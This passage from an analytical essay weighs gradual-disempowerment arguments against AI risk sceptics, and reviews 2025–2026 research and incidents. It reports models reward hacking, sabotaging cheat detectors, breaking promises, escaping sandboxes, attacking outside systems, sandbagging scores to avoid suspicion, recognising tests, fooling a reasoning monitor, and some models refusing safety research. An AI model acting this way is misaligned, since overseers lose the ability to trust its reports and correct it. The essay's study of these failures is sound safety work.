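They had grown more confident by September. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) made the same exception in the main argument of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers. He said the framework holds unless some discontinuity such as self-improvement makes future impacts very different from past ones.

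The sceptics' answer to AI that seeks influence depends on keeping it weak, and they haven't shown that people can do so. Their position is much stronger if no AI systems seek influence, because a system that has the wrong goal but doesn't seek more access won't work around the limits on its access.

### The slow harms, and the races that regulators ended

Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms seriously. They write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding matter far more than rogue machines, because people and organisations cause these harms by using AI for their own ends. They compare this concern to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but they think her story still depends heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about the current path of capitalism. They also think these harms are "unlikely to be existential".

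They state that last judgment without much argument, but their history of industrial safety offers some support for it. Steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and garment factories all competed by skimping on safety, because they didn't bear the cost of the accidents. They stopped once regulators made them bear it. Something similar happened with self-driving cars. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, and losing its licence was a major reason it fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

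In self-driving cars, the careful company won because a regulator could take away a competitor's right to operate. This is evidence against the idea that competition always rewards the least careful firm. In Critch's production web, by contrast, each company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own optimism. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the difference from transport mainly by how easily harm can be traced to its cause. When a car hits someone, investigators can usually find out why, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is harder to trace a teenager's depression or public hostility to a feed, and researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect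 some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

Slow-failure stories are mostly about uses of AI that resemble social media. Citizens can count steamboat explosions, but in Part I of Christiano's story the legislature's AI makes it harder for them to see that anything is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz commented under Christiano's post that this sounded like a description of the present. He thought civilisation had little ability left to get anything that short-term feedback can't measure. That is too gloomy as a general verdict, but people do seem to have a much worse record of correcting harms that are hard to trace.

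The sceptical case also depends on how fast institutions change. Institutions that adopt AI slowly will have time to learn from mistakes, but they may be just as slow to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. They want policymakers to aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, and in 2025 they extended this advice from catastrophes to more diffuse harms. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes existing institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform to keep serving its purpose. Kulveit and colleagues would probably agree, but the two sides differ on whether the reforms will come in time.

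Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI because they think it needs a separate analysis, and this is a large gap. A general whose automated army ignores him can't appeal to the kind of regulator that disciplined Cruise, so the successful regulation they cite gives little reason to expect that he could correct the problem.

### Smarter agents and bigger losses

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?", a blog post he published a few weeks after Christiano's in 2019. He read Christiano's story as one about principals and agents. A principal hires an agent to act for them, but the agent usually knows more about the job and wants something slightly different. For example, a homeowner can't tell whether the roof needed replacing, so the builder can charge more. Economists call this extra money an agency rent.

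Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these losses would explode as agents became smarter, leaving people far worse off than before. He objected that economists have studied agency problems for decades and have found no such effect in their models. People already hire lawyers, doctors and engineers who understand the work much better than they do, and generally benefit from it.

A stripped-down version of a textbook model shows why he has a point. An agent can do real work or fake it, and the employer sees only the total. Doing an amount *e* of real work costs the agent *ce*²/2, and faking an amount *m* costs *km*²/2. The employer pays a share of the measured total, covers the agent's costs and keeps the rest, and chooses the share that leaves the most. Compared with an employer who can observe real work directly, this one loses a fraction of the value equal to

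*c* / (*c* + *k*)

If real work and faking are equally hard for the agent, half the value is lost. If the agent then becomes ten times better at real work, *c* falls to a tenth and the share lost drops to about 9%. If it becomes ten times better only at faking, the share lost rises to about 91%. If it improves tenfold at both, the employer still loses half, but of ten times as much value, and so is much richer than before. The effect of greater intelligence on the share lost therefore depends on whether the agent improves faster at doing the job or at appearing to have done it.

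The employer in this model also cannot end up worse off than with no agent at all, because the employer can always stop paying for results and go without the agent. In slow-failure stories, people usually lack that choice. A police chief who drops the algorithm may lose his job, and a country that drops its automated economy may lose a war. Faking is also only wasteful in the model, whereas in Christiano's story it includes extortion and theft.

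Christiano answered that his story didn't require people to become poorer than they would have been without AI, or the rents on each job to grow. He worried about who would collect the rents. When a dishonest builder overcharges today, he spends the extra money on his family, so it still serves human purposes. If AI systems do most of the world's work and collect the rents, a growing share of influence over the future serves aims that no person holds.

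This is a good reply to Hanson, but it relies on the agentic premise again. Rents add up to influence only if the systems keep what they extract and use it to get more. A police AI that hides complaints wastes some of the public's money but doesn't save any of it. If all AI systems were like that, people would lose some of the benefits of automation every year, which an economist would call an ordinary inefficiency.

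Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's 2020 review, "What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?", concluded that this literature doesn't contradict Christiano's story but isn't very informative about it either. Economists have rarely modelled principals who are much less capable than their agents. Their results often depend on the details of the model, and they usually assume that somebody will enforce the contract, which is in doubt if the courts and the police also run on AI. Carlier and Davidson did think the literature gives some reason to expect AI agents to collect rents even when many systems compete. Hanson is therefore right that economics doesn't predict an explosion of losses, but it doesn't rule one out either.

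### Answering a gradual harm as it unfolds

Five years after that review, Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could leave much of this problem until later. He compared it with two faster dangers, a takeover by AI and a coup by people who use AI. By the time either of those becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt. A gradual loss of influence leaves people time to respond after it has begun, when they will understand it far better and could have very capable AI systems to help them, as long as those systems aren't sabotaging the work.

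He suggested some ways people could correct such problems. If AI systems start to earn large incomes of their own, governments can tax those incomes at more than 50% and give the money to people. If companies sell addictive AI companions, customers who become addicted will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. In the most extreme case, everyone stands to lose everything and so will have an enormous incentive to prevent it.

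Carl Shulman had made a similar point in a comment on Christiano's post. Like Davidson with his two basins, he doubted that a half-aligned world would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks, but people who had already lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

Davidson's argument is strongest where the harm is visible and the remedy is familiar, such as a tax. Waiting is riskier where people gradually lose the ability to respond, as in Clarke's dependency mechanism, where people close the medical schools. The incentive Davidson describes may also come too late, because people who act only once they are close to losing everything will have to rely on whatever influence they have left.

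### Whether anyone is left to hold back

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answers such arguments by saying that competition removes the decision-makers who hold back. The optimists picture a minister or chief executive who sees the danger and slows down, but if a company loses market share through that caution, its board may appoint someone less cautious. Even if every leader is sensible at first, those still in office years later will tend to be the ones who didn't slow down. If competition removed one in ten of the cautious leaders each year, and nobody cautious replaced them, about a third would remain after a decade.

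The reply is strong only where caution costs a company more than recklessness. Where recklessness costs more, as it did at Cruise, competition can remove careless managers instead of careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of Krueger's point when they write that if a person must review every AI decision, usually either the reviewer will become a rubber stamp or a less safe system will win the business. They expect lighter forms of oversight to survive, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. That argument covers mistakes that lose the company money, but not a system that makes money by misleading the public.

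Christiano argues that a society good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized warning, which also counts against a late response. He had in mind events like the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. High-speed automated trading probably contributed to it, and regulators responded by adding circuit breakers that halt trading. If traders had quietly fixed every smaller glitch, regulators might not have acted until a worse crash.

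But Christiano made this argument about influence-seekers, in Part II, and it is much weaker without them. A system that is only badly aimed has no reason to behave well until it is strong. As people give it more to control, it should cause larger failures as well as small ones, and some will be large enough to prompt a correction but small enough to recover from. The harder problem is that people can disagree about what caused a harm even when it occurs in plain view, as they do with social media.

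### Noticing and correcting in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test this view, because many people tried to slow AI down. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure"). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers" reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents of data centres complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

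That is good evidence for the sceptics' basic claim that the public doesn't simply watch a powerful industry do what it likes. In July, Narayanan had said that a political backlash was already under way, and warned that it would grow if AI researchers accepted the automation of their own work without setting limits. But the voters were responding to higher monthly bills and local air pollution, and weren't voting on what AI systems should aim at or how much of the government should run on them. A company that loses a vote in one county can also try to build in another, so the votes don't show that local resistance can slow the industry as a whole.

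In the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. These people see the danger and still have their jobs, so competition hasn't yet removed everyone who wants to hold back. But they appealed to a government for an international effort, as one would expect if Krueger is right that a single company can't slow down safely.

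In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. In November he outlined a law in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

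Sacks charges that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a more careful version of this worry in 2025, when they argued against licences for building powerful AI. They wrote that if only a few companies may build the strongest models, competition falls and a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it. In Clarke's account of lock-in, capture blocks new rules. Here, suspicion of capture could also block them, even if Amodei's motives are good.

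President Trump had also described AI as a race, telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. That same month, safety fears dominated public debate about AI. They were triggered by a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha counts at least one such alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause, and thinks that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails regulation. Whether or not that is fair, people were reacting to a sudden, deadly danger, and they may be much slower to react to a gradual loss of influence that kills nobody.

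People in 2026 noticed many problems with AI, from their electricity bills to the risk of extinction. The corrections that took effect were local, and the national one was still a proposal. This doesn't show whether people could correct AI systems after coming to depend on them, because voters, employees and legislators still had nearly all their usual powers.

Christiano now names a more immediate obstacle to correction, which is competition with China. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of AI that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI but was speaking as a private citizen. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal them partway through,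 and the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Fear of a rival country would then stop a laboratory from correcting a problem it had noticed and wanted to fix, before any AI system had to resist.

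## Does training produce AI systems that seek influence?

In 2022 DeepMind's safety team saw only limited evidence that machine-learning systems develop power-seeking. There is much more evidence to examine now. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured what models pursue at different stages of training, and several models attacked real computer systems during tests that had gone wrong. Some of this resembles Part II of Christiano's story, in which AI systems behave well until they no longer have to. But an AI system can cheat, lie or break into a server without seeking lasting influence. The evidence could show any of four patterns, which differ in how a system would react to correction.

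| Pattern | What the system pursues | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a proxy | A high score, by a trick that worked before | A better measure |
| Seeking reward | Whatever it believes its grader rewards | A new belief about the grader |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | The assigned task, even if others get hurt | Finishing or cancelling the task |
| Seeking lasting influence | A position that outlasts the task | A belief that the position is secure, or out of reach |

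Part II requires AI systems that seek lasting influence. Christiano's later story, in which machines seize the sensors to keep the reports looking good, could happen even if the systems sought only reward.

### Traits that spread by accident

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how this can spread a trait that the grader never checks for. If *T* is the average amount of the trait in a model's answers, one training step changes it by

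Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω × Δ*s*]

Here *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait a given answer contains. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer's text, such as flattery, because the same text is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

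Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these answers also happen to be more accurate than the rest. A training step might then make each flattering answer 10% more likely and every other answer 2.5% less likely. The share of flattering answers would rise to 22%, even though the grader scored only accuracy.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, and the equation tracked this change closely. This is a case of gaming a proxy, because following a suggestion that is right half the time can be an easier way to get reward than doing the arithmetic. A blind guess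 among the four options would be right only a quarter of the time.

Influence-seeking could spread in the same way without any grader rewarding it, but only if it already appears in some of the model's behaviour. In a simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait could not spread if none of the answers had it, however well it would have scored.

The equation is less useful for the hospital's two negotiating systems. They write identical contracts for different reasons, so researchers would have to measure the motive inside the network. That makes the equation's second term a problem, because training may change how the network represents the motive. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the part of the network they measured.

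### Whether models follow their grader

A model that pursues good grades and a model that tries to help will write the same code whenever the grader rewards helpful code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

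Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code the way it believes the grader likes it, the model is siding with the grader over the leadership. The documents never describe AI systems acting on these preferences, so the copies can't be imitating an example. Training the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt also makes it less likely to recognise a test.

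To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership, and tested whether they could tell which was which. They mostly could, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training rather than to the method, and note that the model had started out favouring the grader.

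They then examined four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages, from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, whereas a model that had simply become better at absorbing documents should have shifted in those cases too. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks, but results on others were mixed.

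Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader wants finished tasks roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplies them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents about the grader.

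These results are good evidence of reward-seeking in that training run, but they don't show that the model sought lasting influence, because the method doesn't reveal why a model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that uses it to avoid modification or gain influence later, and both would give the same results here. The kind of influence-seeker Christiano describes would look like a reward-seeker as long as the grader had power over it.

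Training models to cheat on coding tests seems to make them side with the grader more strongly, but by very different amounts. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of coding style by 33 percentage points before others trained it to cheat and by 86 points afterward. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

At least one attempt to find the effect in another model has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. This was a course project on one model and doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seekers.

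### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

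Training reinforces a general strategy on every kind of task, but a narrow trick only on the kind where it works. Suppose a model can score well on a task either by using a trick specific to that kind of task or by working out what the grader wants. At the start, the trick is 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. Each training step multiplies the frequency of whichever approaches work on that task by 1.05, and the 200 steps are divided equally among the kinds of task.

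| Kinds of task | Steps that reinforce each trick | Steps that reinforce working out the grader | Result for each kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | The trick stays 1,000 times as common |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | The trick is about 8 times as common |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | Working out the grader is about 1.5 times as common |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | Working out the grader is about 6.5 times as common |

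The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a lesson about graders transfers perfectly between kinds of task while a trick doesn't transfer at all. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

However, trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy. Variety favours it over narrow tricks too, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeker will exploit those mistakes and an honest model won't. Reward-seeking may also start out more or less common than the honest motive. Redwood Research's theory treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that score as well as possible. Redwood considers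 it far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can change the training so that honest motives score almost as well.

The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run. A proper test would compare runs that differ in how varied the tasks are.

### From cheating to sabotage

The strongest experimental hint of something beyond reward-seeking came in November 2025 from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They used documents or prompts to teach a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. In half of its answers to a question about its goals, its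 reasoning included pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write code that would detect cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

Sabotaging a detector is how an influence-seeker would attack society's immune systems, and Christiano expected influence-seekers to appear inside those systems. But the experiment can also be explained without influence-seeking. Under the persona account of Marks and colleagues, training on cheats could teach a model that it is the sort of character who cheats, and such characters in human writing also tend to lie and sabotage. A character like that would not necessarily have a plan to keep its position.

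One of the remedies supports this reading. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. If rewarded cheating always selected for a hidden long-term aim, changing how the prompt described the cheating should have made less difference.

Members of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments and found some of it (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Anthropic's experiment shows that gaming a proxy can lead to sabotage. Its evidence about lasting influence is only suggestive, partly because Anthropic's researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose environments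 that rewarded cheating.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, another AISI team, tested four advanced models that nobody had trained to cheat. The models worked as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory, and the team found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two Claude models often refused safety research tasks. Refusal can also delay research, but a developer can see it and respond, so it is a poor strategy for a system trying to avoid correction.

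### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, developers and testers disclosed that models had taken harmful actions outside the simulations researchers had planned. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all during security exercises, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

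In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted the models' stated belief that everything around them was simulated as the explanation for their behavior. It withdrew that explanation in September. To study the most serious case, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence out of context were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whichever way let it continue.

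In the four incidents, Anthropic also found recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models, and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. A model that gains access it shouldn't have partly meets the definition of influence-seeking, because it expands its influence as a means to complete its task. But the catastrophe stories depend on systems that keep such access after the task no longer requires it.

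Two details fit this diagnosis less well. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When Anthropic checked the transcript with a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. One of society's safeguards failed, apparently without any adversary trying to defeat it, which weakens the idea that people can easily correct AI systems as long as none of them seek influence.

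Højmark and colleagues cite another case of concealment, from Anthropic's own account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to a task's correct answers without permission. The model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding cheating to protect a score is still reward-seeking, but it takes much the same skill as hiding a more lasting aim.

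When Anthropic looked for the causes of the incidents, it found examples of biased reasoning in its RL runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment training reduced the tendency. By contrast, the o3 study found that grader-following increased during o3's RL run. The selection argument therefore gets some support from the rise of reward-seeking but little from the reasoning behind the incidents, although Anthropic never identified a definite root cause.

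AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test in which the models had open internet access and ran without some of their safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in the incident, by two models, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

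Cyber Daily reports that the tasks were set up to have no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. A model that pursues its task recklessly should stop when it finishes, but it can't finish a task that has no solution. AISI also admitted that it had not thought models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

In the most serious case, according to Out-Law, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that were more severe than it had anticipated. Deceiving outsiders would go further than the four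 incidents Anthropic had found, in which the models did not try to hide what they were doing. Still, the known facts fit an agent recklessly pursuing a task better than one trying to secure a lasting position of influence.

### Tests that models recognise

Newer models seem to behave better. In one set of Anthropic's tests, researchers deliberately weakened a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026).

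If that fall carries over to ordinary use, it is a large improvement in less than half a year and supports the view that developers can correct these faults. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), AISI reported that an early version of the model considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

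As an extreme case, suppose Mythos 5.2 never left the sandbox when it considered that it might be in a test, and suppose it considered this in 96% of scenarios. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it left the sandbox in about 78% of the remaining scenarios (3.1 / 4). Nothing suggests that the true figure is anywhere near that high. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But a low overall rate is compatible with a high rate in the rare cases where a model doesn't suspect a test, and those cases may most resemble real use.

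A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate of harmful behavior. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model that treats a simulation as a game might do less harm in the real world than in the test, while a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might do more. Researchers therefore can't correct every result in the same direction.

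Training beliefs into models, as Højmark and colleagues did, only partly avoids this problem. They found examples in which a model recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test of reward-seeking, and sided with the user because it expected that answer to earn a good grade. Such a model passes the test by seeking reward, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect. In Christiano's terms, the examiners have lost some of their epistemic advantage over the systems they examine, even if those systems seek only a good grade.

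### Patterns that spread between users and copies

Selection can also happen outside the laboratory, when people choose which copies and conversations to continue. In "The Rise of Parasitic AI" (September 2025), the LessWrong writer Adele Lopez collected cases in which chatbots, often OpenAI's GPT-4o, took on a mystical persona during long conversations with users. Encouraged by their chatbots, some of these users then posted text online that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

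A persona that gets people to copy it will tend to become more common than one that doesn't, even without further training. The personas Lopez collected are the clearest case so far of a pattern in AI behaviour that persists by recruiting people. But Lopez found them by looking for posts about them, and a persona that never asked anyone to spread it would leave few posts. The collection therefore can't show how common such personas are, or whether they do anything to protect themselves once people lose interest.

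Selection among copies of one model may have subtler effects. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage", such as all the deployed copies of one model family. The copies inherit a rule for choosing between two objectives. They all face the same situation at once, and it is uncertain which objective will bring rewards.

In the simplest version of such a model, a copy that serves the unrewarded objective leaves no successors. If a fraction *f* of the copies serves objective A, and A brings rewards with probability *q*, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

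*q* ln(*f*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*)

A lineage grows fastest when *f* = *q*. Suppose serving the customer is rewarded 90% of the time, and impressing the customer's manager is rewarded the other 10%. A lineage that always serves the customer dies out the first time only impressing the manager is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage has a tenth of its copies try to impress the manager. This can happen without any copy aiming at the lineage's survival.

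In practice, developers can continue a model family after one bad generation, so giving every copy the same objective rarely ends the family. The theoretical model also describes what selection would favour, not what researchers have observed in deployed systems. Like the personas, it supports Christiano's general claim that influence-seeking patterns tend to gain influence, without showing that today's training produces such patterns in AI systems.

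### What would show that a system seeks lasting influence

By the end of 2026, researchers had established that training can produce models that game proxies, that at least one large RL run made a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes, and that advanced models will sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task. The sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 experiment and the theory that varied training favours general strategies both suggest that training may also produce models that seek influence. But nobody had shown that ordinary training had led a model to give up reward to keep lasting influence.

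The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for this directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about which behaviour leads developers to keep a model in use, while both copies believe that the grader rewards the same thing. A pure reward-seeker would behave the same way under either belief, whereas a model that accepted lower grades to stay in use would be pursuing something beyond the grade. To support Part II, the result would have to hold across many kinds of task, in models not trained to behave this way, and when the model did not suspect a test.

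An incident could provide the same evidence, but the system would have to keep access it no longer needed after finishing its task or being told to stop, hide this from its operators, and later use the access to prevent its own replacement. None of the published 2026 incidents fits that description. However, Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts started from signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that was quietly securing its position inside the company's own systems.

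This gap in the evidence is more reassuring if the first influence-seekers would be clumsy. Christiano's argument predicts that a system that understood its situation well enough would leave nothing to find. But he also expected influence-seekers to cause some visible failures along the way. If training often produced them, some of the early ones should try to take lasting control too soon or hide their attempts badly. Models in 2026 were clumsy enough that people caught them cheating, lying and attacking strangers' computers. Those same models weren't caught trying to hold on to power, which is modest evidence that influence-seeking is still rare or weak.

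## Would AI that serves its owner prevent structural failure?

Suppose developers kept AI systems from seeking influence, and each AI did what its one operator wanted. Researchers call this individual or "single-single" alignment. Accounts in which competition alone removes people from power predict that people could still lose control. Duvenaud, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", defended that prediction in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Critics reply that an owner with a loyal and capable AI would learn of the danger in time and avoid it.

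The two sides debated this in the comments on a post by Critch in 2021 and on "Gradual Disempowerment" in 2025. Much of the debate was about what counts as an aligned AI.

### An aligned firm in the production web

Kosoy commented that the management assistants in Critch's production web were not aligned with their users' goals, so the story described the usual problem of misaligned AI. Critch asked her to name a single decision that showed this.

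Christiano responded that an aligned firm would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. He asked where it would end up spending its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition, he argued, explains why firms build factories but not what happens to the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short while the factories still got electricity, aligned machines should put as much effort into supplying food as into supplying power. An aligned chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading.

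Critch answered that the board itself takes the decisive step by giving up oversight. At first, the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. The chief executive may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. They tell it to go ahead, though they wish other boards would stop doing the same.

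Christiano didn't accept that such a system was aligned. He considered an assistant misaligned if it takes your property and won't return it when you ask, and you can prevent this only by checking on it every day. He said the same of an assistant that does good things only when you can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to your death. He called these central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch said he would have called his firms "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to use Christiano's word.

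Another commenter answered the question about shareholders more directly, arguing that a firm can faithfully pursue a higher share price and still hurt the people who own the shares. It might poison the air they breathe, lock them in as customers and then exploit them, or ruin a competitor they have also invested in. An obedient AI told to raise the share price could do all of this. But this doesn't explain why shareholders who were running out of air would leave those instructions in place.

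### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a quantity that research can increase, and he warned against rounding numbers very close to 1 up to 1. One multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

If a firm's AI kept 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps, it would end up with practically none.

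This assumes that each step keeps only a fraction of what the previous step left, and that nothing restores the losses. That is reasonable for a chain of AI systems in which each one designs its successor and passes on its own errors, but less so for a million separate decisions. If each decision has a 0.01% chance of going against the owner, the chance that none of them does is 4 × 10^−44, and the owner should expect about 100 bad decisions. A hundred overpriced purchases would hardly matter to a large company, but a single mistaken missile launch could be fatal.

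Correction changes the result even for a chain of decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the alignment but each check-in with the board restores it completely, losses accumulate only between check-ins.

| Decisions between check-ins | Alignment left just before the next check-in |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

These invented numbers support Critch's account of the board. Directors who go from checking every 100 decisions to checking every 10,000 lose most of their control over the company, although the AI is no worse than before. But his figure describes a company that never checks, and even weak, steady correction prevents that outcome. If each step also repaired 1% of the accumulated misalignment, alignment would settle at about 99%. If each step repaired only 0.01%, it would settle at about 50%.

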